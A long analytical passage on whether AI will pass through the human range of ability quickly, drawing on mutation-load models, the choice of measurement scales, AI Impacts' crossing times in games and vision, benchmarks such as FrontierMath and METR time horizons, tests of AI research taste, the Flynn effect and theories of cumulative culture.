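Harmful genetic mutations could produce this kind of variation in people. Each generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes some of the old ones because people who carry them have fewer children on average. The number of mutations stops rising when selection removes them as fast as new ones appear. In the simplest textbook model, if each person is born with *U* new harmful mutations and each mutation reduces the number of children by a fraction *s*, the average person carries *U* ÷ *s* of them. If *U* is 1 and *s* is 1 per cent, the average is 100. If the mutations are independent, chance alone gives most people between 80 and 120.

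Some of these mutations could impair thinking, so people would differ in intelligence even if nobody had a better brain design than anyone else. The formula does not include how hard it is to design a better brain, so the same spread could arise whether that was easy or almost impossible.

Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, but this was no sign that it was about to reach the level of a living one. A reader of her post replied that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains that look alike can differ in ways that matter a great deal.

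The same reader asked whether computers might soon become better copies of their existing design. Grace doubted it, because developers usually build the best system they can and so are unlikely to have an excellent design that exists only in broken copies. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a developer may train a good design on too little data or run it on too few computers. More of either would improve the system without a new design.

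The mutation argument weakens the case for a fast crossing but doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts accepts this, saying that nobody can infer much about the pace of AI progress from human variation without knowing what causes the variation. Grace says the variation would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

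Alexander thinks mutations may explain why people differ, but not why the differences look so large compared with the gap between an average person and a mouse. He suggests that humans may be so far above other animals that even a badly impaired human brain would still be well above a chimpanzee's level. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200, an average person might score 100 and the village idiot 50. AI that improved by the same number of points each year would then spend most of its time within the human range.

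But this explanation also supports the case for an explosion. Evolution took humans far beyond chimpanzees quickly by evolutionary standards, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design is in place. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. If he is right, the ease of increasing intelligence explains why the human range is wide and also why machines could go far beyond it.

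### How the choice of measure changes the width

Alexander tries to check his idea against animal brains, but the result depends on whether the gaps between species are measured by division or subtraction. He uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. By division, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger, because a chimpanzee scores 5 times as high as a mouse and a human only 3 times as high as a chimpanzee. By subtraction, the gap between chimpanzee and human is larger, at 5 points compared with 2.

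Raw brain size is similarly uncertain evidence. In a sample of 46 adult men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from about 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was about 550 larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander treats these gaps as roughly equal, but he also calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence. Most mutations that harm the brain probably impair its function without shrinking it.

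In chess, two measures of the same people disagree by much more. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 Elo points and the world champion at about 2,800, or 3.5 times as many. But every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so the 2,000-point gap corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1.

The ratio of 3.5 is less meaningful than the odds, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would lower the ratio to about 2.1 without changing any prediction about who beats whom. The odds have a clearer meaning, but they come from extending a formula far beyond the usual rating gap between opponents, not from records of beginners playing champions.

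Some of Wechsler's ratios have the same weakness. A modern IQ test sets the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. The 2nd and 999th people in 1,000 are about 2.9 standard deviations below and above the average, so they score roughly 56 and 144. If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score roughly 210 and 790.

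| Two people compared | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion and beginner | Elo points | 3.5 |
| World chess champion and beginner | Elo points, with 1,000 added to both ratings | 2.1 |
| World chess champion and beginner | Expected odds | 100,000 |
| 999th and 2nd in 1,000 on an intelligence test | Average of 100, standard deviation of 15 | 2.5 |
| 999th and 2nd in 1,000 on an intelligence test | Average of 500, standard deviation of 100 | 3.8 |
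| People with temperatures of 37.4 and 36.0 °C | Degrees Celsius | 1.04 |
| People with temperatures of 37.4 and 36.0 °C | Kelvin | 1.005 |

A ratio describes the people themselves only if the scale has a true zero and equal units, as length and time do. Wechsler thought of cognitive capacity in roughly this way, and Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* quotes him comparing it with volume, such as the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, whose project published the piece, disagrees with the conclusion Wechsler drew. Lung volume can be measured in litres, but an IQ score mostly records where someone ranks among other people, and a rank doesn't show how much better one person is than another.

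### Does techne vary more than intelligence?

These figures make Jebari and Lundborg's claim that techne varies more than intelligence look plausible. Wechsler found ratios of 2 or 3 among people with little or no equipment, while Shockley found ratios of 50 or more among people in well-equipped laboratories. However, researchers in the same laboratory share much of their equipment, so equipment is unlikely to explain why so many at Los Alamos published nothing while a few colleagues published a great deal. The difference in tasks alone could also make Shockley's ratios larger, because sorting cards is a single repeated action, whereas a scientific paper requires success at many different steps.

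Chess provides better evidence about training, which is part of techne. Every world champion was once a beginner, so training took each of them across most of the range between 800 and 2,800 with the same brain. Most people who trained as hard would not become champion, so talent matters too. We can't separate the two effects using the rating list, because talented players also tend to train more.

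Schooling has had an even larger effect on some skills. A thousand years ago most adults could not write or do written arithmetic, and in many countries today nearly all adults can. This difference can't be expressed as a ratio, because an untrained person scores zero.

A thought experiment from the discussion at Overcoming Bias illustrates how far techne can vary between people of equal intelligence. Two clones of Einstein have the same education until the age of 23. One is then free to do physics and write letters, while the other spends his life in an asylum. Only the first has accomplishments that anyone would admire. The example was originally meant to show that accomplishments are a poor measure of intelligence.

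A simple model shows when the claim holds in general. Suppose that what people can do equals their unaided ability multiplied by the help they get from tools and training. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the variances then obey a standard rule:

Var(log techne) = Var(log ability) + Var(log help) + 2 Cov(log ability, log help)

The last term is positive if abler people tend to get more help, zero if help is unrelated to ability, and negative if less able people tend to get more. Techne therefore varies more than ability unless help goes mainly to the less able. Suppose one person has 2.5 times the unaided ability of another, and one of them gets 10 times as much help as the other. Their techne differs by a factor of 25 if the abler person gets more help and by a factor of 4 if the less able person does, so in both cases it differs more than their ability. It would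 differ less only if the less able person got modestly more help. With twice as much help, for instance, the gap would shrink to a factor of 1.25.

Selective schools and well-funded laboratories try to recruit able people and then give them better training and equipment, which makes the last term positive. A cheap tool that does the whole job, such as a calculator, has the opposite effect. The claim is therefore probably true of research and medicine, where tools add to the user's skill, and false of routine calculation.

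In the figures from Wechsler, Shockley and Zener, some kinds of output vary more than some simple abilities. The two spreads cannot be compared directly, because a ratio of IQ scores and a ratio of published papers have no common unit. None of the three measured the same people on the same task with and without their usual aids.

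## How long does AI take to pass from weak to expert human performance?

On most tasks with a long record, AI took decades to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. On some recent tests, it has gone from failing almost every problem to solving almost all of them in little more than a year. Comparing these periods is a poor way to measure how much progress has sped up, because the older figures compare AI with people, while the newer ones mostly track how many problems in a set it can solve.

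### Games, photographs and eye scans

AI Impacts, which compiled most of the historical dates, at first estimated that AI took about 40 years to cross the human range in chess and draughts and about 25 years in Go. Its researchers later looked at each game more closely and added other tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at a beginner's rating | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human's | 49 years |
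| Draughts | About 1956: Arthur Samuel's program appears on television | 1994: the program Chinook becomes world champion | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012: a program passes a typical untrained person | 2015: a program passes a trained person | 3 years |
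| Spotting diabetic eye disease | 1996: a program is just below expert level | 2016: a program reaches expert level | 20 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The starting figure, about 800 Elo points, is from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. The end date is also debatable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts instead uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 points, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. The top of the human range also moved, with Magnus Carlsen setting the human record of 2,882 in 2014. AI Impacts thinks that record would probably be lower if top players had not been able to learn from chess programs.

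AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* acknowledges that the evidence for draughts is weaker. The case that Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956 rests partly on a story that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it play. Chinook won its title in 1994 because its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six drawn games.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI took more than thirty years to pass from weak to expert human play in Go. But the last part of the crossing was very fast. Alexander notes on Slate Star Codex that no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and that six months later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

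For StarCraft, both the start and the end of this period are uncertain. Korzekwa (2020) bases the start on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The player AlphaStar beat in 2018 was about 13th in that year's championship standings, so the program had reached a high professional level but not necessarily the top. The estimate also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

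The short crossing time for photographs comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A program or person names five things a picture might show, and the answer counts as correct if one of them is right. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81. The best program scored about 72 per cent in 2010 and 85 per cent in 2012, so programs passed the weakest of the five between those years. The better of two trained people scored 94.9 per cent, and a program beat that in 2015 with 95.5 per cent. The crossing took at most five years on these figures, though nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice.

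The medical case covers only the top part of the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says the crossing took about ten years, but the dates it gives are twenty years apart. Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye, and a test for it can miss sick patients or raise false alarms about healthy ones. On average, eye specialists caught 82 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 95 per cent of healthy eyes. The 1996 program caught 88 per cent of cases but cleared only 84 per cent of healthy eyes. Whether it was above or below human level depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

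A program that reaches expert level on one set of scans also may not reach it on another. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs caught between 51 and 86 per cent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

The first complete chess program already played about as well as a beginner, so nearly all the progress needed to reach the top human level took place within the human range. In recognising photographs, programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then only three to pass a trained one. Yudkowsky expects the second pattern, in which AI takes a long time to reach the human range and then passes through it quickly. The patterns probably differ because an "untrained" person has been recognising objects since infancy, whereas someone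 new to chess plays almost as badly as possible.

These tasks are not a representative sample. AI Impacts says that its best-documented cases are board games and that it had not properly investigated arithmetic. A reader of Alexander's post suggested that the record may be skewed because people arrange contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. If machines went from useless to unbeatable at some task within a year, nobody would have had time to organise a tournament. The list therefore probably contains too many slow crossings.

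### What test scores and time horizons measure

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research institute Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent.

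The first score comes from a set of 50 problems, and the second from the corrected set of 43 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Faulty problems may have lowered the first score, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent overall would mean only about 9 per cent on the sound ones.

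Neither score can be read as a position in the human range. Most people would score zero, and a mathematician who can solve the problems in her own field might not know how to start the others. A system that scores 5 per cent could be far ahead of the general public and still behind every specialist in that specialist's own field.

The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent doesn't show how much better the systems became, either. A modest gain in skill could produce that rise if all the problems are about equally hard, but a much larger gain is needed if some are far harder than others. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) describes this problem in computer vision, where programs scored well on standard datasets but people still outperformed them in practical use. Nobody had a measure of how hard each picture was, so progress across the range of human ability was difficult to track.

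METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks, mainly in software, by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. Two months after publishing these figures, METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

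A horizon of 16 hours describes the length of the tasks, not the ability of a person who works for 16 hours. A beginner might never finish a program that takes an expert ten minutes, and so would have a horizon of less than ten minutes. The expert might complete most of the tasks at every length in the set, which would put their horizon beyond the end of the scale. A model with a horizon of four hours is somewhere between the two, but the figure doesn't show how many working programmers the model outperforms.

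Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in ability. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reasons that an AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Its ability would still be finite, so at some point the doublings would have to come faster and faster even if the system were improving at a steady rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing the assumed date when this begins can move the model's date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The note's author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter.

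To measure how long AI takes to pass from weak to expert human performance, researchers would need to give machines and both weak and strong human performers the same problems, with stated limits on time and tools, and repeat the test as the machines improved. Chess comes closest to meeting these conditions because players of every standard have ratings. Many other fields lack comparisons with weaker performers. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that for some tasks, researchers had tested programs only against experts, so nobody could say when the programs had passed beginners or average people.

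### Strange intelligence

Even perfect tests of single tasks would not establish a date on which AI crossed the human range as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that no such date exists. It criticizes the "linear model", in which every mind ranks on one scale and AI climbs from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence.

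Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and they call it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. They see no neutral way to weight the many possible goals and environments. People can recognise objects in a cluttered room but can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. For a long time, computers could do the second but not the first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't, and they expect AI to remain strange. It would then greatly exceed people in some areas while making errors in others that few humans would make.

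Suppose, for example, that an expert scores 100 on each of three skills, while an AI system scores 1,000 for calculation, 100 for writing programs and 5 for choosing what to investigate.

| How to combine the three scores | Expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100 | 368 |
| Multiply them and take the cube root | 100 | 79 |
| Use the lowest | 100 | 5 |

The same system passed the expert long ago by the first rule, is close behind the expert by the second, and has barely begun to catch up by the third.

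Alexander had considered a similar idea when trying to explain why self-driving cars seemed stuck between bad drivers and good ones. The cars had better reflexes than any person but coped poorly with ice or animals on the road. He still found it surprising that great strengths and great weaknesses so often average out to within the human range. The reader's point about contests may partly explain this, because people lose interest in comparing themselves with a machine once the result is obvious.

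Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against drawing large conclusions from single failures. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. The same caution applies to successes, so a high score on an IQ test is not evidence that a language model has the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

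Their argument is convincing against a single date for "human-level AI", but it is weaker against the idea of crossing the range on a particular job, because a job determines which skills count and roughly how they combine. For self-improvement, the relevant job is AI research. If every skill is essential to a job, as in Shockley's account of writing a scientific paper, the second or third rule in the table fits better than the first, and the system's weakest skill largely determines when it can take over.

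### AI research

Researchers often divide AI research into engineering, which includes writing code and running experiments, and "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Developers can train AI on engineering problems that a computer marks automatically. Taste is harder to test, because it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.

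*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested both in a "shadow evaluation". The study used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. It gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent, a system that can carry out a long series of actions by itself. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

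One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for experiments, and full internet access.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the reviewers gave the first a 2 and the second a 1. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

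The agents did much better at the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Human supervisors stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Even specialists had underestimated this ability. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

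The logs show that the agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had first considered, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent.

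Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check that the software around the model had not caused the earlier failure. The result was similar, but this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Lack of money may therefore explain part of its failure, though poor planning caused the shortage.

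The AI's work was clearly below the standard of the original researchers, but how it compares with the work of weaker researchers is unclear. Humans also write papers that conferences reject, and no student or average researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

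*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a separate test of research taste. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. These scores were used to build 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers considered one clearly better. The best model, Fable 5, picked the better proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

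Fable 5 was thus a little over a third of the way from guessing to the researchers' level. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 could be anywhere from no better than guessing to about three quarters of the way. Almost all the other models, including some that are excellent at engineering, were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tries to avoid that problem by ranking papers by how quickly other researchers cite them, but citations also depend on fashion and reputation.

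These results support treating taste and engineering as separate skills, as the AI Futures Project does in its forecasts. METR's simpler model combines them. In the AI Futures model, an "automated coder" can replace all the programmers at an AI company, and a "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the taste of the best human researcher. The next level, a "superintelligent AI researcher", is defined as one whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

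The model assumes that taste grows exponentially along the human distribution, by a factor of about 3.7 for every three standard deviations. The best researchers' ideas would then be only a few times as valuable as a typical colleague's, and a machine would need fewer than two doublings in taste to go from typical to best. The evidence for this is limited. A survey with 12 responses supports the exponential shape within the human range, but Shockley's figures for laboratory output suggest that researchers can differ much more, although output depends on a lot besides taste.

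In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. How long the next stage takes depends partly on how much taste AI has by then and how quickly that taste is improving. The TASTE results cover models released over less than a year, and nearly all of them scored close to chance. That is too little evidence to estimate a rate of improvement, and so to calculate how long AI will take to go from weak to expert human performance.

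## How fast has human techne improved, and what drove it?

Human techne has improved much faster than the brain could have evolved, but far more slowly than AI is improving now. Jebari and Lundborg's argument starts from the first contrast, between a stable brain and growing techne. That contrast holds fairly well for biology but less well for intelligence test scores, which rose a great deal in the twentieth century.

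### Brains and genes

Human brains have not been getting bigger. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and infers that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. A brain can improve without growing, so size alone doesn't show whether human brains have improved.

A new gene takes a long time to spread. In the standard model, a mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, roughly twice as long as people have farmed.

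Human genes may still have changed in this time. Selection can make many existing genes slightly more common at once, which shifts the average of a trait much sooner than a single new mutation can. Yudkowsky also cites evidence that genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began, though much of it may concern skin colour and the ability to digest milk and wheat. The economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested that conscientious British merchants and shopkeepers had more children than others, and that this helped cause the Industrial Revolution. But genetic change cannot explain progress within one lifetime, and people born in 1900 could remember the first powered aeroplane and watch the Moon landing on television.

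### Rising and falling IQ scores

IQ scores have changed much faster than genes. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses for an average rise of about three IQ points per decade over the past century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. The rise adds up to about 30 points over a century, so a person with an average score in 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, lower than about 98 per cent of people.

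Published averages don't show the rise because test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition. Researchers can detect it by giving the same people an old edition and a new one, or the same edition to people born in different years. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 1,187 twins from the Louisville area of Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about three points higher, and average scores fell whenever a new edition was introduced.

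In some countries the rise in IQ scores has stopped or reversed. Flynn and Shayer estimated that Nordic scores had been falling since 1995 by 6.85 points per thirty years, while US scores kept rising until at least 2014 (*IQ decline and Piaget*, 2017). Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues report a decline in German students' ability to solve unfamiliar problems (*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, 2024).

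Some researchers feared that scores were falling because less able parents had more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, tested this by comparing brothers, using scores from compulsory military testing of men born between 1962 and 1991. Brothers share parents, so the younger ones should not inherit worse genes. Yet scores within families rose until about the 1975 birth cohort and then fell, as they did nationally.

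Bratsberg and Rogeberg's first comparison of brothers showed a much smaller fall than the national one. The two matched only after adjustments, including one for men who had no recorded score and whose brothers tended to score badly. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its size. They conclude that environmental factors caused both the rise and the fall, but don't know which ones. The fear about fertility has little support in this region. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* describes a Swedish study in which men with higher scores had more children.

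### Intelligence or schooling?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists represent what the tests have in common with a statistical factor called *g*, or general intelligence. If *g* alone had risen, scores would have risen most on the tests most closely related to it.

In most studies, gains on the subtests were not proportional to *g*, the general factor in intelligence. Giangrande and colleagues found disproportionate gains or shortfalls on eight of eleven subtests. Scores on Coding, a timed symbol-matching test, rose by the equivalent of about five IQ points per decade, while vocabulary showed no clear change. The sizes of these deviations from *g* are uncertain because their single-factor model fitted the data poorly by some standard measures.

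Norway's armed forces have used the same test since 1954, which makes their scores a useful check. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise in scores until 1993 came mostly from puzzles in which recruits complete a pattern of figures, that the later fall came mostly from the word and number questions, and that neither trend reflected a change in general ability.

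*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions that scores may have fallen because people now rely on digital devices for calculation and some of the words in the vocabulary test are out of date. If that is right, better tools helped to lower the scores. A recruit with a phone can calculate faster and more accurately than his grandfather could, so his techne has risen even if he scores lower on an intelligence test taken without the phone.

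Schooling probably explains part of the earlier rise. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) cites a study of more than 100,000 men that used these differences to estimate that an extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* quotes a meta-analysis that found gains of 5.23 points from starting school a year earlier, 2.06 from an extra year of basic education and 1.20 from an extra year of higher education, but describes the last figure as doubtful because the research design was weak. If these gains added up, five more years of basic education at 2.06 to 3.7 points each would raise scores by 10 to 19 points, a large part of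 a century's Flynn effect.

Ritchie and colleagues then asked what schooling improves. They studied 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. Those with more schooling did better on seven of the ten tests than their childhood scores predicted. The model that best fitted the data linked schooling directly to particular skills, with no effect on *g*. Schooling was not randomly assigned, so this result is weaker evidence of causation than the Norwegian reform.

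Some psychologists call the Flynn effect "hollow" because it doesn't follow *g*. Giangrande and colleagues reply that the harm from iodine deficiency or brain injury doesn't follow *g* either, and nobody calls that harm hollow. This is a good reply, and it changes how we should read Jebari and Lundborg's premise. People today are better at some kinds of abstract problem, even without a computer or a library, but they owe much of this to training, which is part of techne. People's inborn capacity has probably changed little, but they now carry more techne in their heads.

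### How culture accumulates

Techne grows mainly through cumulative culture, in which people build up more knowledge and technique over generations than one person could invent alone. Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that many animals use tools and some make them, but only humans keep improving what their ancestors invented.

The process begins with copying. Someone who learns to make a bow from a skilled bowyer doesn't have to reinvent the bow, and can use the time saved to improve it. Inventors can then combine the techniques they have copied. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Most are useless, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of techniques.

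Specialisation lets a group know more than any of its members. Suppose each of 1,000 people can master 100 techniques. If they all learn the same ones, the group knows only 100 techniques, but if ten people learn each technique, it knows 10,000. Larger groups can support more specialists and contain more people who might find an improvement.

Extra people can't speed up every step, however, because many inventions depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of the jet plane, which nobody could have invented at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He thinks the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is the time taken by a long series of discoveries that had to happen one after another.

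### A disputed loss in Tasmania

Societies can also lose techniques. The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones both disappear from the island's archaeological sites at around the same time, a few thousand years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed the losses to the island's small population, which he put at about 4,000.

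In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and do better. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *α* is the typical loss in copying, *β* is how much learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. A large group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the old master, whom the next generation can then copy. Skill therefore rises only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If the typical loss is 8 times the variation, a group needs about 1,700 people to keep the skill. If it is 9 times the variation, the group needs about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

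Critics dispute both the model and its application to Tasmania. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Dwight Read (2006) argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on their environment and way of life, so the Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that people in small societies learn mostly from parents and other relatives, not from the best craftsman on the island. In support of the model, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* that Pacific island societies with more people had more kinds of fishing tool, and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies.

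The archaeological record makes it plausible that the islanders gave up some techniques, but it can't show whether they forgot them or stopped needing them. The equation also describes skills that people pass on by demonstration. Writing and printing weaken the link with population, because a book can preserve a method nobody currently practises. People still have to learn some practical knowledge by working beside someone who has it.

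### Chimpanzees and humans

Cumulative culture is also central to a dispute about what humans gained from having better brains than other apes. Yudkowsky thinks moderate changes to the brain brought very large returns. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same overall anatomy, yet humans have been to the Moon.

He gives two reasons for thinking that returns didn't diminish. First, the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If human ancestors had already been doing all the thinking that helped them survive, more efficient brains would have let them do the same thinking with less tissue, and natural selection would have favoured smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so more thinking must still have been useful. Second, the fossil record doesn't show a slowdown. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to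 *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*.

Stronger selection for intelligence in the later period could have masked diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with tiny benefits hardly ever spread, so each change must still have brought a worthwhile advantage. This supports his claim up to the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, but he accepts that the benefits of further intelligence may have levelled off since then.

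Vinding thinks this account attributes to the brain what culture did. He describes two "zero-to-one" differences between humans and chimpanzees, symbolic language and cumulative technology. Nobody can repeat the step from no science to some science, although people can keep improving the science they have. His best evidence is the timing. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but there was no mathematics to learn. Most of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees therefore appeared long after the difference in brains.

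Yudkowsky had anticipated much of this. He argues that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra, so human culture also depended on better brains. He also doubts that humans have gained most of what sharing knowledge can offer. People can talk, but they can't transfer a complete skill or duplicate their best thinkers, as machines might. If language had already brought most of the benefit, it would be hard to explain the large gains that followed the printing press thousands of years later.

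Vinding could give a good answer to this, which Yudkowsky himself sets out. Going from no sharing to a little may multiply a group's achievements far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. The printing press also partly supports Vinding's position, because it increased human power without changing anybody's brain.

If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, we can't divide credit for the Moon landing between them. Vinding's point about timing is strong evidence that a better mind doesn't quickly become powerful on its own, but it is less relevant to AI, which starts with much of the culture that early humans lacked. How much a better mind would add to an existing culture is a separate question, which we can't answer by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

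### Growth over the very long run

The economist Michael Kremer turned the link between population and invention into a model of almost the whole of human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something and that everyone can use the result. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. He also assumed that, before modern times, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, because populations grew until food per person fell back to subsistence level. Together these assumptions imply that the percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, or

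d*P*/d*t* = *cP*²,

where *P* is population and *c* is a constant. Each time the population doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. This is the same kind of growth as in Solomonoff's example of digital researchers, with a returns exponent of 2.

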